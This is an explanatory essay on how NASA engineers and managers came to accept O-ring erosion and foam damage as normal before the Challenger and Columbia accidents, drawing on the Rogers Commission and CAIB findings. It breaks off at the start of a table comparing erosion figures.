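# How safety margins were lost before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

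## The two Shuttle accidents and what a safety margin is

The Space Shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that NASA, the United States space agency, flew from 1981 to 2011. It carried crews and cargo into low Earth orbit and landed on a runway like a glider. Two of the five orbiters that went into space were destroyed in accidents. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning from orbit on 1 February 2003. Each had seven people aboard, and all fourteen died.

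Both accidents began with a part that had caused problems on earlier flights, a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets and the insulating foam on Columbia's fuel tank. Hot gas had burned partway through some of the seals, and foam had gouged the orbiters' heat shields, though the design did not allow for either kind of damage. The vehicles kept landing safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as something the Shuttle could withstand. Much of the debate about both accidents is over what people could reasonably infer from those safe landings.

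### The vehicle and the two accidents

The winged orbiter was about as large as a mid-size airliner and held the crew, the cargo and three main engines. Those engines drew liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen from the external tank, a 154-foot cylinder under the orbiter's belly and the only large component that NASA threw away after each flight. Two solid rocket boosters, one on each side of the tank, supplied about 80 percent of the thrust at liftoff and burned out after roughly two minutes. The crew had no survivable way to abort while the boosters burned, according to the *Report to the President* (1986) by the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident.

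The orbiter also needed protection from the heat of re-entry. Temperatures could reach 2,750 degrees Fahrenheit at the front edges of the wings, while the aluminum skin underneath had to stay below 350. Ceramic tiles covered most of the hot surfaces. Panels of a carbon composite called reinforced carbon-carbon covered the nose and the front edges of the wings.

The air at the pad was 36 degrees when Challenger lifted off, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Two thirds of a second after the boosters lit, cameras recorded a puff of gray smoke at the right-hand booster's lowest field joint, one of the joints that crews assemble at the launch site. Eight more puffs followed, each blacker than the last, and then the smoke stopped. At 59 seconds a small flame appeared at the same joint. The airstream bent it back onto the external tank and a strut that held the booster's lower end. By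 65 seconds the flame had breached the hydrogen tank. At 72 seconds the strut came away, and the booster swung around its upper attachment into the tank, which collapsed in a huge burn of hydrogen and oxygen. Challenger was flying at nearly twice the speed of sound, and the air loads tore it apart. The crew cabin broke free and hit the Atlantic at more than 200 miles an hour, according to CBS News. The Rogers Commission traced the loss to the seals in that one joint and found no other part of the vehicle at fault.

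Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam around one of the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank, and hit the leading edge of the left wing near the lower half of panel 8 (executive summary, reprinted by Spaceflight Now). The crew spent 16 days in orbit with a breach in the wing. According to investigators cited by the Los Angeles Times (2003), superheated gas entered through the breach during re-entry and melted the wing's internal structure, and the orbiter broke up over the western United States. To test whether foam could do this, investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece into a wing panel at 777 feet per second on 7 July 2003 and knocked out a hole 16 inches square, as Warwick reported for Flightglobal. An earlier shot had only cracked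 a panel, and the size of the hole surprised the testers.

### How a booster joint was meant to seal

Each booster's motor was a steel tube almost 116 feet long and 12 feet across. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, cast the propellant into four segments in Utah and shipped them by rail to Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where crews stacked them, forming three field joints. At each joint, the bottom rim of the upper segment (the tang) fit into a U-shaped channel on the rim of the segment below (the clevis), and 177 steel pins locked the two together.

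Two rubber O-rings, each 0.280 inch thick, ran all the way around the booster in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang. On the side toward the burning propellant, workers filled the space between the segments' insulation with zinc chromate putty, which was supposed to keep hot gas off the rings. The putty was also supposed to help seal the joint at ignition, when the rising pressure would push it outward and compress the air ahead of it. That air would push the first ring, the primary, into the gap between tang and clevis to seal it. If the primary failed, the secondary ring behind it was supposed to seal the gap.

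Thiokol had borrowed much of this joint design from the Air Force's Titan III rocket. In a Titan joint, the insulation of one segment fitted tightly against the next, so the single O-ring could take the full gas pressure but normally did not have to. The Shuttle's O-rings, by contrast, were meant to take that pressure and had only putty in front of them.

The ring had to seal the joint very quickly, because the pressure that pushed it into place also opened the joint. For joints like the one that failed, the Rogers Commission calculated that the gap widened by about 0.029 inch at the primary ring and 0.017 inch at the secondary. If a ring moved too late, gas could leak past it, which engineers called blow-by. Cold made this more likely because cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape. In the Commission's small-scale tests, with tang and clevis starting 0.004 inch apart, the rings did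 not seal consistently without blow-by until the temperature reached 55 degrees.

In this design, hot gas was not supposed to touch the rings, and the Rogers Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA expected it to. Engineers called the loss of ring material to hot gas erosion and measured it as a depth in inches, and the design anticipated none. The same was true of the nozzle joint, which connected the case to the nozzle and also relied on a primary and a secondary ring. Much of the damage in the flight records occurred at that joint.

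### What the foam was for

The liquid hydrogen in the external tank was at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit and the liquid oxygen at minus 297. Without insulation, the propellants would have boiled, and ice would have built up on the outside of the tank, where it could have broken off at launch and hit the orbiter. So the manufacturer sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam and sculpted thicker pieces by hand around fittings such as the bipod struts. The foam was there partly to prevent debris, but it later became a source of debris itself.

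The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes the two original requirements on debris. One required designers to prevent the shedding of any ice or other debris that would endanger the crew, the vehicle or the mission. The other was stricter about the tank and allowed no debris from its "critical zone" on the pad or during ascent, except material that normal heating wore away.

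Because nothing substantial was supposed to come off, the orbiter's heat shield only had to survive impacts with a kinetic energy below 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly that of a penny dropped from a foot. The foam in the July 2003 test had more than 15,000 foot-pounds, some 2.6 million times the specified figure, although a glancing blow delivers only part of its energy.

The Board found that the carbon panels resisted impact far better than the design required, according to the findings printed by Spaceflight Now. This helps explain how a vehicle could fail to meet its debris requirements on flight after flight and still come home. But engineers did not know how much unplanned strength the panels had, because before the accident they knew little about how the panels behaved when foam struck them.

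### Factor of safety and safety margin

A part's factor of safety is the load at which it fails divided by the load engineers expect it to meet in service. Safety margin is a looser term for the difference between the two. In an early test of the booster case, in 1977, Thiokol filled a case with water and raised the pressure to about 1,500 pounds per square inch, one and a half times the pressure of about 1,000 inside a burning motor. The case met its strength requirement, so its factor of safety was at least 1.5 and its margin was at least 500 pounds per square inch.

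Engineers build in a safety margin partly because loads are uncertain. Wind shear during Challenger's ascent made the loads vary more than expected, and the structure withstood them. At liftoff the strut nearest the eventual failure carried 140,000 pounds against a design load of 393,000. The aft field joints were under 13.8 million pounds of tension against a limit of 17.2 million. Design limits sit below the point of actual failure, so the true margins were larger still.

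Materials also have undetected flaws. NASA had each case segment pressurized to 112 percent of its maximum operating pressure before assembly, and inspectors then checked the steel with a magnetic method that could detect cracks longer than 0.1 inch. The Rogers Commission cites an analysis of a crack at that limit, 0.1 inch long and 0.05 inch deep. After 80 uses, it would have grown to 0.122 by 0.061 inch, still too small to make the case burst, and the plan was to reuse a case no more than 20 times.

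Engineers set a design margin before a part flies by comparing the expected load with the tested or calculated load at which the part would break. The margin can allow for damage. For example, it can be acceptable to fly a part with a small crack if inspectors can find larger cracks and engineers know how fast cracks grow and what size would make the part fail.

Damage that a part happens to survive is much weaker evidence. It shows that the part held under that flight's conditions, such as the temperature, the hole in the putty, or the size and angle of the foam that struck it, but not how much worse things could have gone. Where engineers expected no damage at all, the definition above fails because it divides by the expected value, which is zero. To get a number anyway, somebody has to replace the zero with the damage seen so far, which is how the O-rings came to have a supposed "factor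 of three". That substitution assumes that past flights have already shown roughly the worst that can happen. But the damage was itself a sign that the engineers had misjudged the conditions in the joint, which gave them little basis for that assumption.

A part can have margin in one respect and none in another. On the morning of the accident, Challenger's booster case had ample strength to spare and the structural loads were within limits everywhere, but the seal failed.

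### Criticality, constraints and the reviews before a flight

NASA ranked parts by the consequences of their failure. Criticality 1 meant that the failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew and that the part had no backup. Criticality 1R meant that the consequences were the same but the hardware was redundant, so all of it had to fail first. NASA classified the booster joint as 1R in November 1980 because it had a second O-ring. In December 1982 Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, moved it to Criticality 1. Marshall's management had concluded from tests that once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, the joint could open too far for the second ring to seal.

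That change conflicted with NASA's requirement that every flight subsystem be at least "fail-safe", meaning able to suffer a failure and still complete the mission successfully. A joint with only one dependable ring did not meet that requirement. On 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch, an official at NASA headquarters signed a waiver, a formal decision to fly without meeting a requirement.

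The heat shield never needed such a waiver, because the rule exempted it, along with the primary structure and pressure vessels. Spaceflight Now reported testimony to the Columbia investigators that described the heat shield as a Criticality 1 system whose designers had accepted early on that they could not give it a backup. So by 1983 NASA did not officially recognize a backup for either the joint or the wing's leading edge, and the safety of each depended entirely on the margin in its first line of defense.

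A launch constraint was a warning about a particular problem. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, any open problem on a part of Criticality 1, 1R, 2 or 2R was a constraint until somebody fixed it or gave sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Managers could also waive constraints, and they did so repeatedly with the O-rings. NASA used the label In-Flight Anomaly for problems seen on a completed flight. A named organization then had to resolve the problem, or show that it posed no threat, before the next launch. An anomaly was "in-family" if NASA had seen it before and believed it understood it. In the 1980s, Marshall described such damage as within the "experience base".

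These judgments fed into the Flight Readiness Review, a ladder of meetings that certified each launch:

- At Level IV the contractors, Thiokol among them, certified in writing that their hardware was ready.
- At Level III the project managers at the NASA centers reviewed those certifications. For the boosters this meant Marshall.
- At Level II the program manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston took certifications from every element of the Shuttle.
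- At Level I, about two weeks before launch, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired the final review, with the center directors and senior contractor staff present.

A Mission Management Team took over responsibility 48 hours before launch and kept it until the crew had left the orbiter after landing. It held one more formal meeting the day before launch. In 2003 this team had to judge the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit.

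Each level of review heard mostly what the level below chose to bring up, so a problem that a project manager regarded as settled might not reach headquarters. The Rogers Commission found that the officials running Levels I and II did not know about the launch constraint on the O-rings, or the six consecutive waivers of it, when they reviewed Challenger's readiness for its last flight.

### Who produced the evidence

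Most of what we know about the Challenger decision comes from the Rogers Commission. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, chaired it, and its members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride and the physicist Richard Feynman. It held public hearings, collected memoranda and problem reports going back to the 1970s, and had tests run by NASA staff who had taken no part in the launch. It delivered its report on 6 June 1986. The commission wrote that in the first days after the accident, NASA had seemed to be withholding information.

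The main source for Columbia is the CAIB. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, it was formed within a day of the accident under Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, and finished its investigation in about five months. The Board worked from launch film, wreckage and impact tests, and it studied the decisions through readiness-review documents, meeting minutes and anomaly reports going back two decades.

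Some of these records are stronger evidence than others. A memo from 1978 or a review chart from 1985 shows what someone was willing to write down before knowing the outcome. Testimony came later, from people who knew that seven astronauts were dead and that their own conduct was under examination, so it is most useful where a document supports or contradicts it. Scholars have since re-examined the same papers, most notably the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what she found in the Challenger files.

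## How flight reviews came to accept O-ring erosion, 1977 to January 1986

The 1977 water test that proved the strength of the booster case also gave the first sign of trouble in its joints. Engineers had attached instruments to a small port between the two O-rings, according to *An Accident Rooted in History*, the chapter on the joint's past in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers report). They expected rising pressure to bend the tang and clevis toward each other and squeeze the rings harder, but the metal bent apart. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structures work at Thiokol, testified that the gap at the primary ring had opened by as much as 0.052 inch. This movement, which engineers called joint rotation, occurred because the joint was thicker and stiffer than the steel wall on either side of it, so when the wall bulged outward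 it levered the joint open.

Both rings leaked, but Thiokol did not conclude that the design was bad. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall, the company had put the same rings through 20 cycles of pressure and release, and they leaked only in the last few. Its engineers reasoned that the repeated cycles had worked the rubber into the gap until it tore. That was a fair reason to discount the leak, since a motor is pressurized only once in a flight. But it did not explain why the joint opened when the company's analysis had predicted it would close, and Thiokol scheduled no further test to find out why.

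### Objections at Marshall and the change of rating

Several engineers at Marshall thought the test had exposed a design fault. In October 1977 Leon Ray, of the center's solid motor branch, called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended redesigning the tang. In January 1978 his branch chief, John Q. Miller, signed a memo that Ray had written, which warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". In a second memo a year later, they objected that the gap forced the primary ring to seal by squeezing into an opening, against normal industry practice, and that the movement could lift the secondary ring off its sealing surface. A copy went to George Hardy, then Marshall's booster manager. The Commission found no reply from the chief engineer to whom Miller had addressed both memos, and Thiokol apparently never received either. In February 1979 Ray took the data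 to two O-ring manufacturers, who told him that the gap was larger than their experience covered.

Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol, mainly because the test firings kept going well. Seven full-size motors fired between 1977 and 1980 without a leak. But those motors lay on their sides, and workers crawled through the hollow core of the propellant after assembly to pack extra putty into any gaps, which protected the joints better than those on the motors that flew. In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing the Shuttle before its first flight asked for firings with propellant at 40 to 90 degrees and for a burst test with one O-ring removed. NASA replied that the tests already done or planned were enough, and the committee did not press further.

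The joint's rating of Criticality 1R, which meant that it had a working backup, was doubtful from the start. NASA and Thiokol staff wrote in the 1980 entry that they did not know whether the second ring would seal if the first one failed after the motor had reached 40 percent of its pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle program at the time of the accident, said that he would have rated an item with that wording Criticality 1 instead of 1R.

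Marshall removed the R, for "redundant," from the joint's criticality rating in December 1982, but many of the people involved still thought the joint was redundant. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the justification for flying with one dependable ring, in which he also argued that the joint moved too little to unseat the second one. Glynn Lunney, who had run the program in Houston, testified that he had expected the backup ring to work except when the dimensions of the parts happened to combine unfavorably. Neither the official list of critical items nor the waiver includes that exception.

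Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver at headquarters in March 1983, remembered the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Two officials told investigators that headquarters had approved the waiver so that the next mission, STS-6, could fly, but Weeks denied any connection. Eleven days before he signed, Lawrence Mulloy, the new booster manager at Marshall, told the Level I review that the change of rating was not an open item.

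### What the reviews heard about each flight

Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981, on STS-2, the second mission. It burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring, deeper than on any other field joint that NASA recovered before Challenger. Marshall's engineers traced the damage to a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil and expected refrigerating the putty before assembly to prevent another. They notified headquarters, but nobody raised the erosion at the reviews for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

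After the accident, investigators matched the O-ring damage on each flight with the charts managers had shown at the reviews that followed. The main cases come from *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The rings are primary rings unless marked otherwise.

| Flight | Joint | Depth of erosion (inches) | Wording at the next reviews |
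|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Right aft field | 0.053 | None |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Left forward field; right nozzle | 0.040; 0.039 | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Right forward field; left nozzle, with blow-by | 0.028; 0.046 | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Right center field and left forward field, both with blow-by | 0.038; 0.010 | "Acceptable risk" |
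| 51-B, April 1985 | Left nozzle, with blow-by; secondary ring of the same joint | 0.171; 0.032 | "Closed" |
| 51-I, August 1985 | Left nozzle | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Right nozzle; left center and aft field, blow-by only | 0.075; none | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Right nozzle; left nozzle, with blow-by | 0.039; 0.017 | "Within experience base", then "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
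| 61-C, January 1986 | Right nozzle; left aft field | 0.011; 0.004 | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

Thiokol's problem report on O-ring damage from the tenth flight, 41-B, brought erosion into the flight reviews. On 2 March 1984 the company briefed Marshall on the damage and mentioned the STS-2 erosion, by then more than two years old, for the first time in any readiness review. Within a week the charts referred to "acceptable" erosion, because a calculated worst case was slightly shallower than the damage a ring had withstood in a laboratory test.

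Some engineers who saw the argument were uneasy with it. George Morefield, chief engineer at United Space Boosters, wrote to Mulloy that he thought the Shuttle joint was more likely to fail than the Titan joint it was based on. He pointed out that if a jet of gas burned through the first ring, it would hit the second through the same hole. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, called Thiokol's plans for solving the problem "very weak".

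Headquarters approved the next flight and asked Marshall for a formal review of how crews sealed the joints. It marked the task as outside the Flight Readiness Review, so no launch had to wait for the results. Marshall delivered the review in August 1985, more than 16 months later. In the meantime, the subject could easily be left out of flight reviews. After the next flight, 41-C, Thiokol prepared charts on a nozzle ring with 0.034 inch of erosion for a meeting with Marshall's director but did not present them, and no one reported the erosion at the Level I review.

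By September 1984 Mulloy was comparing the O-ring damage on 41-D with an "allowable" depth. Engineers normally use "allowable" for a limit that designers set before flight, but Thiokol had worked out this limit after finding damage.

Flight 51-C, in January 1985, worried people more. Its O-rings were at about 53°F at launch, the coldest yet, and gas had got past the primary ring in two field joints. Most earlier damage had been impingement erosion, in which a jet of gas burns a spot on a ring that has already sealed. On 51-C, gas had also flowed around rings that had not yet sealed, which strips rubber away much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, described it as a race between the ring sealing and burning away. He said the grease behind one ring was jet black over more than 100 degrees of the joint's circumference.

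Mulloy sent an urgent request for a full history of O-ring damage, and Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed briefing yet on 8 February. For the first time the company named temperature as a cause, writing that "low temperature enhanced probability of blow-by". It still concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". The briefing got shorter at each higher level of review. Four days later the Shuttle office at Marshall received 18 pages. The Level I review on 21 February received only a chart or two, which did not mention temperature and described the damage as an acceptable risk because the exposure was short and the seal was redundant. NASA had officially ruled out relying on that redundancy two years before. The Level I review was also for mission 51-E, which never flew. Because of payload problems, NASA flew 51-D instead, and its reviewers did not go back over what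 had happened on 51-C.

From September 1985, flight reviews usually described O-ring erosion as "within experience base". This was a seriously flawed test of safety because each bad result widened the range that counted as normal. After 51-B, the deepest erosion on record for a nozzle joint was 0.171 inch, so the 0.064 inch on 51-I fell well within the range, even though the ring with 0.171 inch of erosion had failed to seal. At a hearing in May 1986, the chairman of the Rogers Commission suggested to Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor under Mulloy, that a near accident could in this way become a reason to fly.

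### Where the records disagree and what they leave out

The Commission's documents disagree on some details. The erosion depth for the 41-B field joint is 0.040 inch in the appendix on the reviews, 0.03 to 0.050 inch in Marshall's problem report, and 0.065 inch in a memo Coates wrote that same month. The next Level I review is dated 27 March 1984 in the appendix and 30 March in the chapter on the joint's history. According to the chapter, nobody mentioned the 61-A damage at Level I, but the appendix quotes the line in which Mulloy reported the nozzle erosion. That line covers only the nozzle, so on either account Level I apparently did not hear that gas had passed the primary ring in two field joints.

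The last two flights before Challenger show what people meant by "no anomalies" in flight reviews. Marshall's booster managers heard about the 61-B damage on 2 December 1985, but nine days later participants in the Level I review were told that there were no anomalies. Somebody had therefore decided that known damage no longer counted as an anomaly. Mulloy later explained that once NASA had accepted erosion and come to expect it, he no longer considered it an anomaly that needed resolving before the next flight.

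The identical phrase about 61-C is much weaker evidence of the same habit. That mission launched on 12 January 1986, and the Level I review for Challenger was on 15 January. Mulloy testified that he learned of the 61-C damage only after that review, when crews had taken the joints apart, and that he reported it at the meeting the day before Challenger's launch. His chart was wrong, but he may have had nothing to conceal. The episode shows that managers could certify a flight before anyone had looked at the seals from the previous one. The same thing had happened in the spring of 1985, when the worst damage, on 51-B, went undiscovered for eight weeks while another Shuttle flew.

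Review charts are good evidence of what managers wrote and passed upward, but poor evidence of what anyone believed. The Commission concluded that NASA had played down the problem in its briefings. *The Challenger Accident* argues instead that engineers and managers at Marshall had studied the joints, sincerely thought them safe and reported what they thought. Some evidence from before the accident fits this view. Documents at Thiokol and Marshall kept calling the joint 1R long after its classification had changed, which is easier to explain if people thought the backup worked. Marshall also put far less effort into the joints than it had into the Shuttle's main engines.

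But much of the defense rests on testimony and interviews given after the accident, and the lack of a protest in the files does not prove that people were confident. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, testified that he had thought the company should ship no more motors until it fixed the seal. Asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Even if the managers were sincere, they may not have had good grounds for their confidence.

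### The leak check that damaged the putty

Part of the damage came from a test meant to make the joints safer. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped nitrogen through the port into the space between the two O-rings to see whether the pressure held. At first they used 50 pounds per square inch (psi), but the putty could hold back that much pressure by itself, so a joint with a bad primary ring could still pass. This became a greater concern after the original manufacturer stopped making its putty. NASA chose another brand in May 1982 and first flew it in the summer of 1983. The new putty was harder to pack and gave less protection from heat.

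NASA and Thiokol raised the leak-check pressure to 100 psi in November 1983 and then to 200 psi, beginning with the field joints on 41-B. The nozzle joints followed in April 1985, though 51-B still flew with its nozzle joints tested at the lower pressure. At 200 psi the nitrogen would always blow through the putty, so if the pressure held, the O-ring must be sealing the joint. But the nitrogen also left holes in the putty, normally about an inch wide. When the motor lit, jets of hot gas came through those holes and burned the ring where they struck. Tests in 1984 showed that the damage was worse when the hole was small and the space behind the putty was large. A narrow jet takes longer to fill a large space, and it keeps burning the ring until the pressure evens out.

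The check also pushed the primary ring toward the propellant side of its groove, so at ignition the ring had to move across the groove before it could seal. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol already knew this, according to the U.S. House of Representatives report on the accident.

At the May 1986 hearing, Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, presented Mulloy with the nozzle-joint figures. Problems had occurred on one of eight flights with a leak-check pressure of 50 psi, five of eight at 100 psi, and seven of eight at 200 psi. Mulloy replied that he could not draw a conclusion from a single variable, because the putty and the way workers applied it had also changed, and the reused case segments were probably less round. His objection to the counts was reasonable, but other evidence also linked the leak check to erosion. Miller had warned in February 1984 that the check might be displacing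 putty. In April, Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, studied the erosion history and concluded that the higher pressure might be making erosion more likely. Small test firings without putty did not damage the rings. Mulloy agreed that holes in the putty were the main cause of erosion and that the leak check was one source of the holes.

The link between leak-check pressure and damage is less clear for the field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger, than the Commission reported. The Commission wrote that over half the missions had field-joint erosion or blow-by after the pressure rose to 200 psi. Its own list of flights shows five out of 15, or six counting a flight on which gas heated one ring but did not erode it. Those six include the four coldest launches before Challenger, all at 63 degrees or below. At 66 degrees and above, two of 11 flights had field-joint damage after the change,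 compared with one of eight recovered flights before it. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that cold did more harm to the field joints than the leak check did.

Marshall missed the effect of cold partly because it considered the nozzle and field joints together. Mulloy told investigators that he could find no correlation between temperature and damage because there had been damage on both warm and cold flights. That is a fair description of all the joints taken together, since the nozzle joints were damaged in any weather. The pattern appears only when the field joints are analyzed separately and flights without damage are included. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done that analysis, which left both unprepared when, the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers objected to launching in the cold.

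### The launch constraint and its six waivers

On 25 June 1985 Thiokol took apart the left nozzle joint from 51-B, which had landed early in May. Gas had eroded the primary ring to a depth of 0.171 inch, about 60 percent of its thickness, and then eroded the secondary ring. Mulloy told the Commission that this was a "new and significant event" that his team "certainly did not understand". The erosion of the primary ring was nearly double the 0.090 inch that managers had presented to earlier reviews as the worst possible.

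Thiokol's engineers thought the ring had never sealed, and that putty had hidden the defect when the nozzle passed its leak check at 100 psi. Their remedy was to check every later nozzle at 200 psi. The higher pressure was a sensible way to catch defective rings, but it meant that more joints would fly with holes in their putty. On 2 July, one week after the discovery, Mulloy presented the problem to the Level I review as closed.

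Just over a week after that review, Marshall's tracking system showed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. Marshall's own rule allowed the constraint to be lifted only after a fix or with good reason to expect no recurrence. Mulloy, however, testified that it required him to look at the latest damage, check whether it was within the experience base and "address" the matter at the Flight Readiness Review. He had imposed the constraint and had the authority to lift it, and he did so for six flights in a row: 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. For 51-F, the written grounds were that the leak check confirmed the seal and that rings had survived deeper erosion in tests. Mulloy was claiming that the joint could withstand the damage if it happened again, not that it wouldn't happen again.

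Sally Ride asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint as well. She said the failure on 51-B had shown that the analysis for the nozzle joint was wrong, so the similar analysis for the field joint should at least be suspect. Mulloy answered that erosion of a secondary ring was new and had seemed more serious than anything observed before. But the field joint was the one whose secondary ring NASA had officially stopped counting on. Marshall had kept a separate problem record for the field joint since February 1984, and its entry under "launch constraints" was "none".

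Mulloy also confirmed to Ride that he had never said explicitly at the higher reviews that there was a constraint and that he had waived it. NASA's rules required him to report constraints to the program office in Houston. A 1983 change had made this requirement easier to overlook. To reduce paperwork now that the Shuttle was supposedly operational, the office stopped asking Marshall for reports on problems with hardware that was Marshall's alone, though Marshall was still meant to report problems with Criticality 1 items.

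These managers were willing to delay a flight. After STS-8, in 1983, they found excessive erosion in a booster's nozzle, a separate problem from the O-rings. Some people thought STS-9 could fly with the nozzles it had, but Mulloy disagreed. NASA rolled the vehicle back from the pad and replaced the booster's aft segment, which delayed the launch by about two months. For the O-rings, the managers had tests and calculations that seemed to make a delay unnecessary.

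### Boisjoly's memo and the August briefing

Boisjoly drew a different conclusion from the damage on 51-B. In *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, dated 31 July, Boisjoly (1985) told Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, that the company had "mistakenly accepted" a policy of flying without fear of failure while it studied possible fixes. If what happened in the nozzle joint happened in a field joint, he wrote, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball", because the second ring could not respond as fast as the joint opened. He thought a failure would kill the crew and perhaps destroy the launch pad. He asked for a team to start work on the problem at once, with the field joint as its first priority.

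Boisjoly wrote the memo for people inside Thiokol, and Marshall officials later said that no Thiokol engineer had raised serious safety concerns with them. The memo is still important evidence because, six months before the accident, an engineer who knew the joint well had identified the part that would fail and explained why its backup might not work.

Lund announced a task force on 20 August. The day before, Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion, in response to the 1984 request. They reported erosion in 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. They rated the field joint the highest concern, called the lack of a good second seal there "most critical" and recommended reducing joint rotation as soon as possible. But they concluded that it was "safe to continue flying" as long as every joint passed the 200 psi leak check,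 had no contamination around the seals and met the requirements for O-ring squeeze.

The conclusions did not mention temperature, although recent tests had shown that O-rings recovered their shape more slowly in the cold. In June Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then separated the plates at about the speed at which the joint opened. At 100 degrees the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Russell sent these results to Marshall on 9 August, and wrote in the same letter that the second ring would have only a slight chance of sealing once a third of a second had passed after ignition. Even 2.4 seconds was far too slow by that standard. The briefing ten days later presented the rings' resilience as important to the seal, as David Acheson,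 a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out at the May 1986 hearing, but it left out the effect of cold. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about low temperatures making the sealing problem worse.

The Commission judged that headquarters had heard enough on 19 August to require a fix before the next flight. That flight, 51-I, launched eight days later. That autumn the task force had only five full-time engineers in a company of 2,500, and on 1 October Ebeling began a progress report with the word "HELP!"

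### How the problem came off the books

Russell testified that in a December conference call, Marshall staff asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more, including the O-ring erosion. On 6 December he wrote a letter giving 17 reasons for closing it, among them the task force's work and the tests still to come. Four days later his superior, Allan McDonald, forwarded the request to Marshall. When the Commission asked Russell why he would close a problem he was still trying to solve, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

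The tracking system's staff noted on 18 December that they had received the contractor's closure. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, they entered the problem as "considered closed". Mulloy and Wear both testified that this was a mistake. They said they had decided to keep the item open, but Wear had never answered McDonald's letter. The staff made the entry without the required signature, which supports Mulloy and Wear's account.

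Mulloy said that the error had kept the constraint from coming up at Challenger's reviews. This is a little puzzling, because the last of those reviews took place on 15 January, more than a week before the final entry. If the paperwork had that effect, it must have been because of the December note.

The closure probably made little difference to the launch. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he had never known of it and had thought the constraint was still in force. When Keel asked whether he had in effect waived the constraint for Challenger too, he said he had.

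## The O-ring "safety factor of three" and Feynman's criticism of it

Mulloy kept waiving the launch constraint because he believed a ring could lose far more rubber than any field joint had lost in flight. He had laboratory tests to support that belief. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers summarized the tests as one number. According to the chronology in the Rogers Commission report, they agreed there was "a substantial margin to erode the primary O-ring by a factor of three" relative to the previous worst case. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programs, then read out the company's reasons for launching and faxed its recommendation to Kennedy and Marshall.

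The safety factor of three was flawed because of what the tests left out and which flight's O-ring erosion Thiokol chose as the divisor, although the tests were real and the division was correct.

### The cut-ring tests

Thiokol simulated erosion by cutting material out of O-rings and putting them under pressure. A ring missing 0.095 inch sealed at 3,000 psi, as did one missing 0.125 inch, nearly half its thickness. A burning motor reached only about 1,000 psi, so a damaged ring that had seated properly could hold about three times the pressure it would meet. That is a respectable factor of safety in the ordinary sense, but the factor of three the managers agreed on compared depths of erosion.

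On 29 February 1984, after the O-ring erosion on 41-B, Keith Coates at Marshall complained that Thiokol had not addressed how well an eroded ring would seal, and that Marshall had asked for data "to justify their confidence in the degraded O-ring". By 8 March the 0.095-inch test, which Thiokol had run on a full-scale cross-section of the joint, had been added to the flight review charts.

The date of the 0.125-inch result is less certain. The Rogers Commission found it in the justification for STS-6, which flew in April 1983, but the 1984 charts cited only the smaller cut. When Alton Keel suggested at the May 1986 hearing that the larger figure had come later, Mulloy agreed and linked it to hot-gas tests, though he may have been thinking of a different test.

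In the cut-ring tests, the damage was complete before pressure was applied, but in a motor, hot gas could burn the rubber while the ring was still moving into place. Mulloy also testified that Thiokol had run its 27 full-scale tests of damaged rings and grooves at ordinary temperatures. So the tests showed that a notched ring could hold pressure once it was seated, but not that a cold, stiff ring would seat before the gas got past it.

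Jerry Mason, the senior vice president at Thiokol's Utah plant, testified that the managers accepted that cold might slow the primary ring and allow some blow-by and erosion. Then somebody reminded them of the 0.125-inch test. They reasoned that a late ring would lose some rubber, but that a ring could lose a good deal and still seal. They were treating a question about how quickly the ring sealed as one about how deeply it eroded, which was sound only if a late ring always sealed in the end.

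### Which erosion to divide by

The size of the margin depended heavily on the erosion that Thiokol compared with the test result.

| Cut at which a ring still sealed (inches) | Erosion used for comparison (inches) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
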